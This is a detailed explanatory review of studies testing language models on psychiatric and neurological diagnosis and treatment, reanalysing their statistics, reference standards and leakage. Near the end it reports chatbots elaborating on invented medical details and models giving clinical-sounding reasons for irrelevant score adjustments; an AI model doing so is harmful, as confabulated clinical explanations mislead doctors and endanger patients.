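Perlis and colleagues ran each of the 50 cases 20 times, varying the patient's race and gender, so the model's percentages are out of 1,000 runs. The model with the guideline ranked the optimal drug first in 508 of them. They calculated the published confidence interval, 47.7% to 53.9%, as if the runs were 1,000 separate cases. The runs are closer to 50 repeated cases, because the model's randomness was set to the minimum. For 50 independent cases, the interval would be about 37% to 65%. The lead over the plain model is probably real, because both versions answered the same cases, but its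 size is much less certain than it looks.

The guideline mostly changed the order of the list, since the model already had the optimal drug in its top five 91% of the time without it. The guideline also didn't make the advice safer. A poor drug appeared in 120 runs with it and 108 without it, a difference well within chance. Perlis and colleagues suggest that guideline text makes harmful recommendations rarer, but they are comparing this study with an earlier one on different cases, in which GPT-4 made at least one poor choice 48% of the time. The 12% figure doesn't mean that 12% of patients would be harmed, because the poor drug may have been fifth on the list, and two of the three specialists may have had no objection to it.

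Those specialists barely agreed with one another, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.22. The model with the guideline had a kappa of 0.31 against their combined ranking. A pooled ranking is easier to agree with than any one person's, so the higher kappa does not show that the model is a better specialist than they are.

A later study shows how much results depend on which specialists set the reference answers. Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression*, had two experts rank treatments for each of 20 cases. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model with a summary of guidelines in its prompt, was run 16 times on each case and ranked the experts' top choice first in 114 of 320 runs (35.6%). Community clinicians chose that treatment in 12 of 91 answers (13.2%), and a second group of expert psychopharmacologists chose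 it in 9 of 140 (6.4%).

If other experts pick the "optimal" drug only about one time in sixteen, the label mainly reflects the opinion of the two people who chose it. The model may have scored higher only because the guideline summary matched their preferences. A more useful result is that the model never listed a drug the experts considered poor, although there were only twenty cases, and two experts probably name fewer poor options than three would. Still, a list that reliably leaves out dangerous drugs would help the woman who has already tried two antidepressants, even if psychiatrists disagreed about its order.

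### Too many diagnoses

When the task is diagnosis, models tend to find most of the right disorders but also add several others. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tested three models on teaching cases from a companion book to the DSM-5-TR. GPT-4o, the best of the three, found 76.7% of the diagnoses that the case writers intended, but its positive predictive value was 40.4%, so about six in ten of the diagnoses it gave were not among those intended.

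The team, based at the University of California, San Francisco, then had the models follow expert decision trees, which lead to a diagnosis through a fixed series of questions. The positive predictive value rose to 65.3%, but sensitivity fell to 70.9%. The trees first needed some rewording because, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, the models had confused substance use with the side effects of medicines and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel foreign to the person having them. The value of the trade-off depends on which diagnoses are lost. Dropping a doubtful anxiety disorder from the woman's list does little harm, but dropping bipolar disorder could lead to the wrong drug.

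*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), a second study, tested two other remedies on 106 cases from the book. The cases had 163 intended diagnoses in all. One remedy was to use reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. The other was a check in which software showed the model its own diagnoses in pairs and prompted it to decide whether the patient needed both.

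| Model | Correct diagnoses, before and after the check | Wrong diagnoses, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 124, 121 | 133, 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 125, 120 | 108, 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 127, 121 | 86, 67 |
| o3-pro (reasoning) | 135, 126 | 48, 40 |

The reasoning models made fewer wrong diagnoses without missing more of the right ones, although they may differ from the other models in more than their reasoning. The check removed 54 wrong diagnoses and 3 correct ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 8 wrong and 9 correct ones for o3-pro. Sarma and colleagues rate o3-pro with the check as the best combination and conclude that hand-written checks still help reasoning models. The counts make it doubtful that the check helps o3-pro, the strongest model. They found no statistical evidence that the check worked differently in reasoning models, but acknowledge that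 the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

### Neurologists against a model with textbooks

In a widely cited study, *Specialized Large Language Model Outperforms Neurologists at Complex Diagnosis*, Barrit, Torcida and colleagues (2025) compared a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) model with 13 neurologists, five of them senior residents. The model scored 86% and the neurologists 55% on five cases adapted from articles in the journal *Neurology*, with difficult diagnoses such as Susac disease and lymphoma inside the blood vessels. The model was GPT-4 Turbo running in Neura, a commercial system that searched a collection built mainly from neurology textbooks. Some of the study's authors work for Neura's maker.

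Participants first listed and justified possible diagnoses, then received further results and gave a final diagnosis. Two senior neurologists marked the answers without knowing that an AI had taken part. The 86% and 55% are percentages of the highest marks anyone earned over both stages, not of cases diagnosed correctly. On the first list alone, the model scored 85% and the neurologists 46%.

The neurologists had to write that first list from memory, while the model could search its textbooks. They could look things up for the final diagnosis, and the model's lead shrank from 39 points to 17 (88% against 71%). The residents outscored the board-certified neurologists, 66% to 48%, and the best resident scored 81%. Barrit and colleagues suggest this is because residents have broader recent training, whereas older colleagues have specialized. If so, the test favored broad recall, which a textbook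 search also provides.

Gorenshtein and colleagues list this result as a gain from RAG, from 55% to 86%, but the 55% is the neurologists' score. Nobody tested GPT-4 Turbo on these cases without the textbooks, so the study cannot show what retrieval added.

The model's lead looks smaller in a study with more cases. *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies* compared ChatGPT-4o, without any special collection of textbooks, with 36 neurologists on 100 real cases of widespread nerve damage. The model named the right leading diagnosis in 65.5% of cases, compared with 63.0% for neurologists who did not specialize in nerve disease, a difference that could be due to chance. It was better than these neurologists at listing alternative diagnoses and choosing confirmatory tests, but specialists in nerve disease outperformed it on most measures.

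### When retrieval helps

Retrieval seems to raise scores most when the retrieved text resembles the answer key. In *A multi-agent approach to neurological clinical reasoning*, Sorka, Gorenshtein and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 305 questions from Israel's neurology board exams, with and without a standard neurology textbook to search. With the textbook, GPT-4o's score rose from 80.5% to 87.3%. The stronger o1 gained less, going from 90.9% to 92.2%, and the score of Meditron-70B, a model trained for medicine, fell from 52.9% to 41.2%. LLaMA 3.3-70B gained 3.9 points on the board questions but only 1.4 on neurology questions from a US licensing exam. Sorka and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely the textbook matched the board exam.

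They got a much larger gain for LLaMA, from 69.5% to 89.2%, by splitting the work among five agents that classified the question, broke it down, searched, answered and checked. Adding text to the prompt can also lower scores. In the study of filmed interviews by Lenz and colleagues, including the rating system's definitions raised GPT-5.1's score from 70% to 72% but lowered the average of the ten models from 63% to 61%. CapyEngine, which searches a database of DSM criteria, did worse than plain ChatGPT-4o on the broader lists, but it ran on the older GPT-3.5, which may fully explain the difference.

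The bipolar study fits this pattern. Specialists know the guidelines, and one of the three had helped write one, so a model with a guideline in its prompt starts out closer to their opinions. Excluding that specialist did not change the results much, but the other two had presumably also read the guidelines. It is reasonable to want a tool to agree with a guideline, but a tool can do that without choosing the drug that works.

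### What a written case leaves out

A vignette gives the reader the results of clinical work that somebody has already done. One of Barrit and colleagues' cases supplies a muscle enzyme level of 4,753, abnormal liver tests and a scan showing shrinkage deep in the brain. In a clinic, a neurologist would have had to think of ordering those tests. A vignette about the man who collapsed would likewise include the clues that a neurologist has to ask his colleague for. Sarma told PsyPost that diagnosing from vignettes is "a much easier task than real-world diagnosis". Vignettes also leave out questioning and examining the patient, the part of the job in which clinicians have the clearest advantage.

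The answer to a test case may also be in the model's training data, a problem known as leakage. Many test cases come from published sources that print the diagnosis alongside the case. *PsychiatryBench*, a large question set with 467 items on diagnosis, draws on established psychiatric texts. A model trained on such a text may recall the answer without working it out.

To check whether the cases had leaked into the training data, Sarma and colleagues gave each model the opening of a case and asked it to continue word for word. No model reproduced a single sentence exactly. This is reassuring, but a model could still associate a case with its diagnosis without reproducing the wording, and Sarma and colleagues accept that exposure in training may have helped. The neurology comparison provides similar indirect evidence from a case of neurosarcoidosis first published in 2019. The model included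 the right diagnosis in its first list but then dropped it for the same wrong one that most of the neurologists chose, so it was evidently not repeating the published article.

New cases protect better against memorization. The questions that Almomani and colleagues used had never appeared anywhere, and GPT-4 Turbo could not have memorized the specialists' rankings of treatments for Perlis and colleagues' bipolar cases, because those rankings did not yet exist. This protection does not last. Perlis and colleagues offer their cases for use in later studies, and a newer model may have trained on them by then.

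Finally, the mix of patients is artificial. Of the 106 DSM cases, 105 had at least one disorder. Every model diagnosed something in the remaining case, although the prompt had said there would be "one or more" diagnoses. If the set also included 106 healthy people and o3-pro gave each of them one diagnosis, 135 of its 289 diagnoses would be correct, instead of 135 of 183, and its positive predictive value would fall from 74% to 47%. The model might do better if the prompt allowed for healthy people, but one such case is too few to test this.

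### Interviews with simulated patients

Simulated patients address the first of these problems, because the model has to gather the history itself. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) studied a model that interviews a patient by text, then submits a ranked list of diagnoses and a treatment plan. They suggest it could be used to prepare for an appointment, with a clinician checking everything. The team, led from Google DeepMind, trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, on simulated interviews and compared it with the same model without this training, using the same instructions for both.

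In the main experiment, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios, once with the trained version of the model and once with the untrained version. They held back important facts, such as a failed treatment or a physical symptom, until the model asked about them or earned enough trust. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them. The trained version scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. Its list of diagnoses was appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the untrained version. Its recommended treatment was comprehensive and appropriate in 47% of interviews, compared with 27%.

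The untrained version did poorly mainly because it ended its history-taking too soon. Although instructed to take a structured history, it typically sent 8 messages before finishing, while the trained version sent 60. A written vignette would have hidden this problem.

Because psychiatrists' time is expensive, Schmidgall and colleagues also used a second LLM to play patients and a third to grade the interviews. Across 127 scenarios, the trained version missed at least one critical question in 61% of interviews, and the untrained version in 97%. Such omissions are hard to catch afterwards. Software that blocks dangerous prescriptions, for example, does not help when the model never asks whether a patient has been saving up pills. In 256 further scenarios designed to provoke mistakes, some of which hid a crisis behind a harmless-sounding complaint, the trained version failed to send the patient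 to urgent care in 33 (12.9%).

The simulated patients were easier to interview than the psychiatrists who played patients. On the same 60 scenarios, the trained version's interviews took 16 messages with simulated patients and 60 with psychiatrists. The automatic grader scored the benefit of training at 0.34 with simulated patients and 0.21 with psychiatrists, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit in a given scenario with simulated patients was almost unrelated to the benefit with psychiatrists (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 is perfect). A developer could therefore use simulated patients to learn which of two versions is better, but not by how much or for which patients.

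Even with psychiatrists playing the patients, the test differs considerably from a clinical interview. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that psychiatrists may portray disorders too neatly because they know the expected symptoms. Text also leaves out signs such as slowed movement and intoxication. The scenario's author still decides the correct diagnosis and how often each disorder appears. Only one psychiatrist graded each transcript, so the study could not measure agreement between graders. It also had no human interviewers for comparison, so a clinic cannot tell whether missing a critical question in 61% of interviews is worse than its own staff's performance.

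## Tests on the records of real patients

Unlike written cases, hospital records are private, so a model has probably not seen them in training, and they describe the patients a hospital actually admits. In a typical offline test, researchers take each record as it stood at some point, such as the day of admission, ask the model for a diagnosis or a treatment, and compare its answer with what the hospital decided. The score also depends on the notes, which already reflect somebody's opinion, and on how strictly researchers mark the answers.

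### Nearly 10,000 psychiatric admissions

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients from six psychiatric centers in China. The notes contained the main complaint, the history of the illness and the psychiatrist's examination. The researchers removed the name of the admission diagnosis and asked each model, in Chinese, for the most likely diagnosis. The reference standard was the discharge diagnosis, although there are doubts about the reliability of such diagnoses. Pairs of psychiatrists scored each answer without knowing which model had produced it, giving two points for an exact match, one for a near miss and none for a wrong diagnosis.

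GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases, came close in 16.3% and was wrong in 12.0%. GPT-3.5 matched it exactly in 68.8% of cases and GLM-4-Plus, a Chinese model, in 69.3%.

The study also reports a weighted F1 of 0.881 for GPT-4, which sounds much better than 71.7% but comes from the same answers. F1 is a kind of average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and the weighting makes common diagnoses count for more. The F1 is higher mostly because Sun and colleagues counted near misses as correct when they calculated it. One of their examples is answering "mood disorder" for a patient with a manic episode. That might be enough to send the patient to the right ward, but a psychiatrist could not prescribe from it, because mania and depression need different drugs. Answering "anxiety disorder" for generalized anxiety disorder is a much smaller error, but both answers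 count as fully correct.

Weighting also obscures results for rare conditions. Only eight patients had autism or a related disorder. GPT-4 found all eight, but its positive predictive value of 31% implies that it flagged 26 people in total. An unweighted average would give these eight patients as much influence as the 3,646 with mood disorders. The published unweighted averages are 0.712 for GLM-4-Plus and 0.655 for GPT-4. They do not match the scores for the ten groups of disorders, which average 0.78 and 0.79 respectively.

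GPT-4 did better with older patients. It gave the exact diagnosis for 61% of patients under 18, 70% of those aged 18 to 35, 75% of those aged 36 to 59 and 79% of those aged 60 or over. Sun and colleagues suggest that older patients have more stable symptoms and fuller records. For the youngest group, the mix of diagnoses may matter more. GPT-4 was exactly right for only 45% of the 635 patients with behavioral and emotional disorders that begin in childhood. If all of them were under 18, its accuracy for the other patients under 18 would be 69%, almost the same as for those aged 18 to 35.

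Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human comparison, so it is hard to say whether 71.7% is good. They could have made a rough comparison by checking how often the admission diagnoses they removed matched the discharge diagnoses.

### What the psychiatrist has already decided

Like a vignette, a psychiatrist's note gives the model the results of clinical work. If a woman says she hears her neighbors talking about her through the wall, the psychiatrist has to decide whether she is overhearing real conversations, misinterpreting ordinary noise or hallucinating. Once the note reads "auditory hallucinations, poor insight", the model only has to match a clinical description to a diagnosis.

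Sun and colleagues also left drug names in the notes. A patient who already takes lithium probably has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and clozapine points strongly to schizophrenia. When the researchers reviewed a sample of cases, they found no phrases that consistently gave away the diagnosis, but they accept that mentions of these two drugs may have raised some scores. Running the models again with drug names masked would show whether they did, and would take little extra work.

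GPT-4 has done much less well with patients' own words. Ford, Pevy and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence diagnose seizures based on patients' descriptions?*, gave it transcripts from 41 people describing their attacks, 16 with epilepsy and 25 with functional seizures. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%) was 57% without a worked example and 64% with one, according to the table in Gorenshtein and colleagues' review. Three neurologists averaged 71% on the same transcripts. Even experts found the descriptions hard to use without the rest of the clinical information, so the input partly explains the model's low score. The Chinese study also covered different disorders, so comparing the two does not measure how much a clinician's notes help.

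### Free chatbots against neurologists in Milan

Maiorana, Marceglia and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Neurological Practice*, compared the models with neurologists, which the Chinese study did not do. They took 56 consecutive admissions to a neurology department in Milan and kept the 28 patients who had come for a diagnosis and did not already have one. In September 2024, they gave these patients' emergency records and histories to the free versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini. They assessed the neurologists by comparing the suspected diagnosis at admission with the one at discharge.

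Of the 28 patients, the neurologists diagnosed 21 correctly (75%), ChatGPT 15 (54%) and Gemini 13 (46%). The chatbots also recommended unnecessary tests in 17% to 25% of cases, but the researchers did not count the neurologists' unnecessary tests, so we don't know whether the chatbots did so more often than the neurologists.

The researchers pasted unedited records into ChatGPT-3.5, used a brief prompt and entered one patient after another in the same session, so an earlier case could influence a later answer. A hurried doctor might misuse a chatbot this way, but the test is a poor measure of what the chatbot can do. The model was also old by then, so its scores are a weak guide to how current models perform. The neurologists had another advantage because they had seen the patients.

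The neurologist saw the patients but still made the same mistake as both chatbots in two cases. All three diagnosed a stroke or similar event in a patient who turned out to have a damaged nerve in the arm and in another who was having epileptic seizures. If an emergency record already points toward a stroke, a second reader, human or machine, may well agree, and a tool that makes the same mistakes as the doctor is not much use for checking the doctor's diagnosis.

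### Clot-dissolving treatment for stroke

An ischemic stroke happens when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot with tissue plasminogen activator (tPA) or pull it out through a catheter (thrombectomy). tPA can cause bleeding in the brain. In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the emergency records of 100 stroke patients in Haifa. The model rated each treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings from five runs. They compared these ratings with the treatment each patient had received and with the opinion of a stroke specialist who did not know the outcomes.

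GPT-4 recommended thrombectomy for all 42 patients who had undergone it. It also recommended tPA for 11 patients against the specialist's opinion, a result that later reviews cited. Gorenshtein and colleagues report this as 11 of 105 cases, although the study had 100 patients, and treat it as evidence that models tend to recommend intervention.

The counts in the paper make that interpretation doubtful. The specialist recommended tPA for 41 patients. GPT-4 recommended it for 35 of those patients and 11 others, or 46 in all, and the treating doctors gave it to 48.

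| GPT-4's recommendations on tPA | Compared with the specialist | Compared with actual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by both | 35 | 38 |
| Recommended by GPT-4 only | 11 | 8 |
| Not recommended by GPT-4 only | 6 | 10 |

GPT-4 therefore seems to recommend treatment too often compared with the specialist and slightly too rarely compared with the doctors on duty. The specialist and those doctors disagreed about whether to treat at all in 18 of the 100 cases, while GPT-4's advice differed from the specialist's in 20 and from the doctors' in 22. After reading GPT-4's explanations, the specialist preferred its advice in 3 of the 20 cases and found it acceptable in 2 more.

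Some of the remaining disagreements are worrying regardless of the totals. In one case, GPT-4 attributed weakness on the right side of the body to a narrowed artery on the right side of the brain, which mainly controls the left side of the body. In another, it favored treating a man with advanced cancer and cognitive decline, but the specialist would not have treated him because he was receiving palliative care.

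Shmilovitch and colleagues also argue that the written history matters a great deal, because the area under the curve (AUC) for agreement with the specialist fell from 0.85 to 0.72 without it. However, they ran the model without the history only once per patient, and averaging five runs had improved the results. The AUC was also 0.72 with the history included but the model's randomness turned off, so much of the fall may come from the loss of averaging.

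### Predicting a complication after a brain hemorrhage

Some patients who survive a burst aneurysm in the brain later lose blood supply to part of it, usually between the third and fourteenth day. This complication, delayed cerebral ischemia, is hard to predict, especially in a sedated patient who cannot be examined properly. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-5.5 Thinking on 216 patients from one hospital in Turkey. The model and two experienced intensive care specialists estimated each patient's risk three times, using data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5. A separate panel determined that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 had not, but could not decide for the other 15.

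Ay and colleagues tested whether the model was "non-inferior", meaning not worse than a specialist by more than a margin fixed in advance. They chose a margin of 0.10 in AUC, which another stroke study had also used. That margin is generous here because the better specialist's AUC on day 1 was 0.724, only 0.224 above guessing. A model with just over half of that advantage would still count as non-inferior.

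The model met the criterion against both specialists in all three phases, with AUCs of 0.703, 0.709 and 0.747. But it gave a percentage from 0 to 100, while the specialists chose one of four ranges. This helps the model, because AUC gives only half credit for a tie. If a model puts the risk at 48% for a patient who develops the complication and 30% for one who does not, it gets full credit for ranking them correctly. A specialist with the same estimates has to put both patients in the 26–50% range and gets half credit.

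When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's percentages into the same four ranges, its day 1 AUC fell to 0.666. That was 0.058 below the first specialist's (confidence interval 0.012 to 0.109 below) and 0.046 below the second's (interval reaching 0.105 below). Both intervals crossed the non-inferiority margin, so the study no longer showed non-inferiority in the day 1 phase, though it still did in the other two.

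The four-range comparison is the fairer test of whether the model estimates risk as well as the specialists do, because they might also have ranked patients better if the researchers had let them give percentages. The original comparison still has some merit, since a real tool would display the percentage and a doctor could use the extra detail. The model also did not clearly outperform SEBES, a simple score for brain swelling on the first scan, which had an AUC of 0.716.

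GPT-5.5 gave less false reassurance than the specialists. It rated 12% of the patients who developed the complication as low risk on day 1 and 3% by the last phase, while the specialists' figures ranged from 12% to 23%. It did this by raising more alarms, and rated only 31% of the patients without the complication as low risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. The extra monitoring may be justified if it catches a dangerous complication, but a doctor could get the same effect by using a lower threshold.

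### What a positive answer is worth

As in the first-seizure example, a positive answer is worth less where epilepsy is rare. The epilepsy study with 100% sensitivity and 26.7% specificity is a clear example, though a small one. Brigo, Broggi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence (ChatGPT 4.0) vs. Human expertise for epileptic seizure and epilepsy*, describe it as exploratory. Gorenshtein and colleagues list it as prospective, with 37 patients. With that many patients, a specificity of 26.7% means that the model correctly ruled out epilepsy in either 4 of 15 people without it or 8 of 30. Even with 30, the true specificity could plausibly be between 14% and 44%.

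If the published figures were exactly right, they would have the following consequences for 1,000 people.

| | Half have epilepsy | A tenth have epilepsy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 367 | 660 |
| Positive predictive value | 58% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 63% | 34% |
| AUC of the yes/no answer | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The AUC depends only on how well the tool separates people with epilepsy from people without it, so it is the same whether a tenth or half of the patients have epilepsy. But when only a tenth have it, about seven in eight positive answers are wrong. A neurologist who knows only the AUC therefore cannot tell how many false alarms to expect.

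Accuracy depends on the mix of patients, and it can be especially misleading when few of them have the condition. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) tested five models on transcripts of 555 people talking about stressful experiences, using structured diagnostic interviews as the reference standard. The highest accuracy for depression was 86%. Since only 14.6% of the participants had depression, a program that always answered "no" would have been 85% accurate while missing everyone who had it.

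A larger epilepsy study by the same lead author also has this problem, but the model's errors follow the opposite pattern. Brigo, Broggi and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT 4.0 Diagnose Epilepsy?*, used the emergency records of 597 people who had definitely had a seizure. They asked ChatGPT whether each case met the official definition of epilepsy, which excludes, for example, a seizure caused by alcohol withdrawal. Sensitivity was 17.6% and specificity 81.4%. The model agreed with the neurologists in 58% of cases, but answering "no" every time would have agreed in 64%. Its positive predictive value was 34.8%, and 36.2% of the whole group had epilepsy, so a positive answer did not make epilepsy more likely.

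Before the test, the researchers had given ChatGPT the definition and corrected it on eight example cases until it got all eight right, but this success evidently did not carry over to real records. *Large Language Models in Epilepsy Care*, a conference abstract that reviews this literature, gives sensitivities from 17.6% to 96.9% and specificities from 26.7% to 81.4%. The highest sensitivity is slightly below the 100% that Gorenshtein and colleagues report, but the difference hardly matters when the range is so wide. Calling a model "good at ruling out epilepsy" makes little sense without specifying the patients and the question.

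### Calibration and decision curves

If a tool gives percentages, researchers also need to check its calibration, because a tool can rank patients well enough to have a high AUC even when its percentages are badly wrong. In the stroke study, GPT-4 predicted which patients would die within 90 days with an AUC of 0.89, higher than two specialized models achieved on the same patients. Its average estimate of the risk of death was 55.1% for the 13 patients who died and 31.5% for the 87 who survived, which adds up to about 35 expected deaths. A doctor who repeated these percentages to families would have frightened many of them needlessly.

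GPT-5.5's percentages in the hemorrhage study were much closer to the actual outcomes, although somewhat too high in the last phase. The confidence rating given with each prediction was less useful, averaging about 74 out of 100 when the model was right and 73 when it was wrong. About a quarter of the predictions rated 75 or higher were wrong.

Decision-curve analysis goes a step further and asks whether acting on the tool's answers would do more good than harm. It starts from the lowest probability at which a clinician would act. Suppose a neurologist would order an overnight EEG for anyone with at least a 20% chance of epilepsy. At 20% there are four people without epilepsy for every one with it, so the neurologist accepts up to four unnecessary recordings to find one case, and each unnecessary recording counts as a quarter of a case. In general, if the threshold is *p*,

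net benefit = true positives − false positives × *p* / (1 − *p*).

In the clinic where half the patients have epilepsy, this gives the epilepsy tool 500 − 367/4, or 408 per 1,000 patients. Ordering an EEG for everyone gives 500 − 500/4, or 375, so the tool helps a little. In the clinic where a tenth have epilepsy, the tool gives 100 − 660/4, or −65, which is better than ordering an EEG for everyone (−125) but worse than ordering none (0). A neurologist in the second clinic would do better to ignore the tool, unless they consider a missed case so much worse than an unnecessary EEG that they would set the threshold well below 20%.

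A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so clinicians who weigh these harms differently can each read it at the threshold that suits them. Ay and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or nobody as high risk, mainly at low to moderate thresholds, and that its curve largely overlapped with the specialists'. The curves come from one hospital and might look different at another.

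### What the record leaves out

All these calculations use the record as it stands, but its gaps are ambiguous. If the note about the man who collapsed doesn't mention light-headedness, he may have denied it or nobody may have asked. A model that gets only the note can't tell which, whereas a neurologist can ask him and check his tongue for bite marks.

Even a word-for-word transcript loses tone and usually loses pauses. "I'm managing fine" means something different when a patient says it flatly after ten seconds of silence than when she says it briskly. Losing these cues might have contributed to some of the errors that Zhu and colleagues found. GPT-4.1 Mini was less likely to report a disorder when its written explanation mentioned coping, support from others or normal functioning. For anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, its explanations mentioned more symptoms in the cases it missed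 than in those it caught. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and nobody tested whether giving it the audio would have helped.

Researchers also tend to exclude cases with incomplete records or unclear diagnoses. Sun and colleagues excluded 2,896 of 12,819 cases (23%) for these reasons. Shmilovitch and colleagues excluded incomplete records, and Brigo and colleagues left out seizures they could not classify clearly. As with disputed diagnoses, leaving these patients out probably makes the published scores higher than the tools would achieve in everyday use.

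### Later information in the input

A patient's record can also include early effects of the event that the model is meant to predict, and researchers must exclude these from the input. The hemorrhage study handled this unusually well because Ay and colleagues checked for it. The model's AUC rose from 0.703 on day 1 to 0.747 with data up to day 5, but 16 of the 60 patients with the complication already had signs of it by day 5. For them, a falling coma score may have been the complication itself, in which case the model was partly detecting it rather than predicting it. Among the 185 patients without signs by day 5, the extra data barely raised the AUC, from 0.706 on day 1 to 0.710 in the last phase.

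Later information can also enter through the choice of patients, even when the text itself contains none. Shmilovitch and colleagues included only people whose final diagnosis was stroke, which no doctor knows for certain when the patient arrives. Their test therefore could not show whether GPT-4 would recommend tPA for someone whose weakness followed a seizure. Ay and colleagues excluded 13 patients who died or were declared brain-dead before day 5, so even the day 1 predictions cover only patients who survived to day 5. The excluded patients had been much sicker on arrival than those included.

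Readers can spot such problems only if a study describes its input in detail. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* to standardize these descriptions. The guideline has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every type of LLM study. Ay and colleagues followed it. They reported the dates of testing, the fixed prompt, and that they opened a new chat with memory turned off for every prediction. But the website showed them only the label "GPT-5.5 Thinking", so another team could not be sure of testing the same version.

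A prospective offline test is the most reliable protection against leakage, because the hospital stores the tool's answers before anyone knows the outcome. It takes longer than a study of old records but needs few extra resources. It also makes it harder to leave out patients with missing notes or uncertain diagnoses.

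## Tests of whether results survive a change of wording, patient group or model

Even a prospective offline test scores a tool on only one doctor's description of each patient. Another doctor would have described the same patient differently, and a tool that changes its diagnosis with the wording is unreliable even if its average score is good. Researchers check for this with a perturbation test, in which they keep the clinical facts fixed, change one thing that should not matter, and count how often the answer changes. They don't need to know the right diagnosis, which is an advantage in psychiatry.

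Suppose a hospital copies 100 notes, each about a possible first seizure, and adds to each copy only that the patient owns two cats. A tool reads both versions of each note.

| | Copy: epileptic seizure | Copy: faint |
|---|---|---|
| Original: epileptic seizure | 52 | 9 |
| Original: faint | 3 | 36 |

The tool diagnosed an epileptic seizure 61 times from the originals and 55 times from the copies. Twelve patients got a different diagnosis, but the totals differed by only 6 because the changes in the two directions partly cancelled out.

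LLMs usually generate text partly at random, so some of these 12 answers might have changed without the cats. The hospital can estimate how many by running the original notes twice. If 4 of the 100 answers differ between identical runs, the cats account for roughly 8 of the 12 changes. It is less clear that the cats push the tool towards diagnosing faints, because a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely.

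Models give more repeatable answers when researchers lower the setting that controls randomness. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 192 written cases at two very low settings, and the diagnoses at the two settings matched 97.5% of the time. A doctor using an ordinary chatbot usually can't change this setting.

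A perturbation test cannot replace a test of accuracy, since a tool that diagnosed fainting in every patient would pass it. Small tests can also be falsely reassuring, because even if the answer changes in none of 50 pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as 6%.

### Irrelevant details

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 patients, each with 15 features such as age, current diagnosis and depression score. Four models rated each patient's risk of hospitalization. The researchers then added up to 50 details they considered irrelevant, such as eye color and whether the patient likes chocolate, five at a time. They used four versions of the instructions and ran each combination five times, for a total of 44,000 ratings.

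The abstract reports a significant effect across all models and instructions, but the detailed results are more mixed. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and instruction, scores drifted further from the original as details accumulated. Eight of these results remained significant after the study's correction for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini drifted under all four instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted under only one, and that result was not significant after the correction.

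The biggest jump came with the first five details, and Panda and colleagues conclude that even a little irrelevant information can make a model unreliable. But some of that jump comes from how they measured it. They took the absolute difference between the average of five runs with the extra details and the average of five runs without them. With no details added, this difference is zero by definition. Once details are added, it will almost always be above zero even if they have no effect, because two sets of runs rarely have exactly the same average. Comparing a second set of runs on the unchanged profiles with the first would show how much of the jump is noise.

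The list of irrelevant details also includes exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might reasonably consider. Some answers made adjustments that are harder to defend, adding 0.5 to the risk score for having a driver's license and subtracting 0.2 for donating blood, each with a clinical-sounding reason. The instructions partly invited this by asking how much each feature contributed, and the stated contributions may not be what moved the score.

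Scores were generally most stable when the instructions told the model to act as a clinical expert, and least stable when they demanded a formal, logical approach. A hospital would also want to know how many patients' scores cross the threshold between going home and being admitted, which an average change in score does not show.

### False details and mistaken beliefs

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 300 medical queries that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate reduced these errors significantly. A tool passes if it points out that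 it does not recognize the laboratory test. Ignoring the invented test would be safer than inventing an explanation, but it would not alert the doctor to the mistake in the record.

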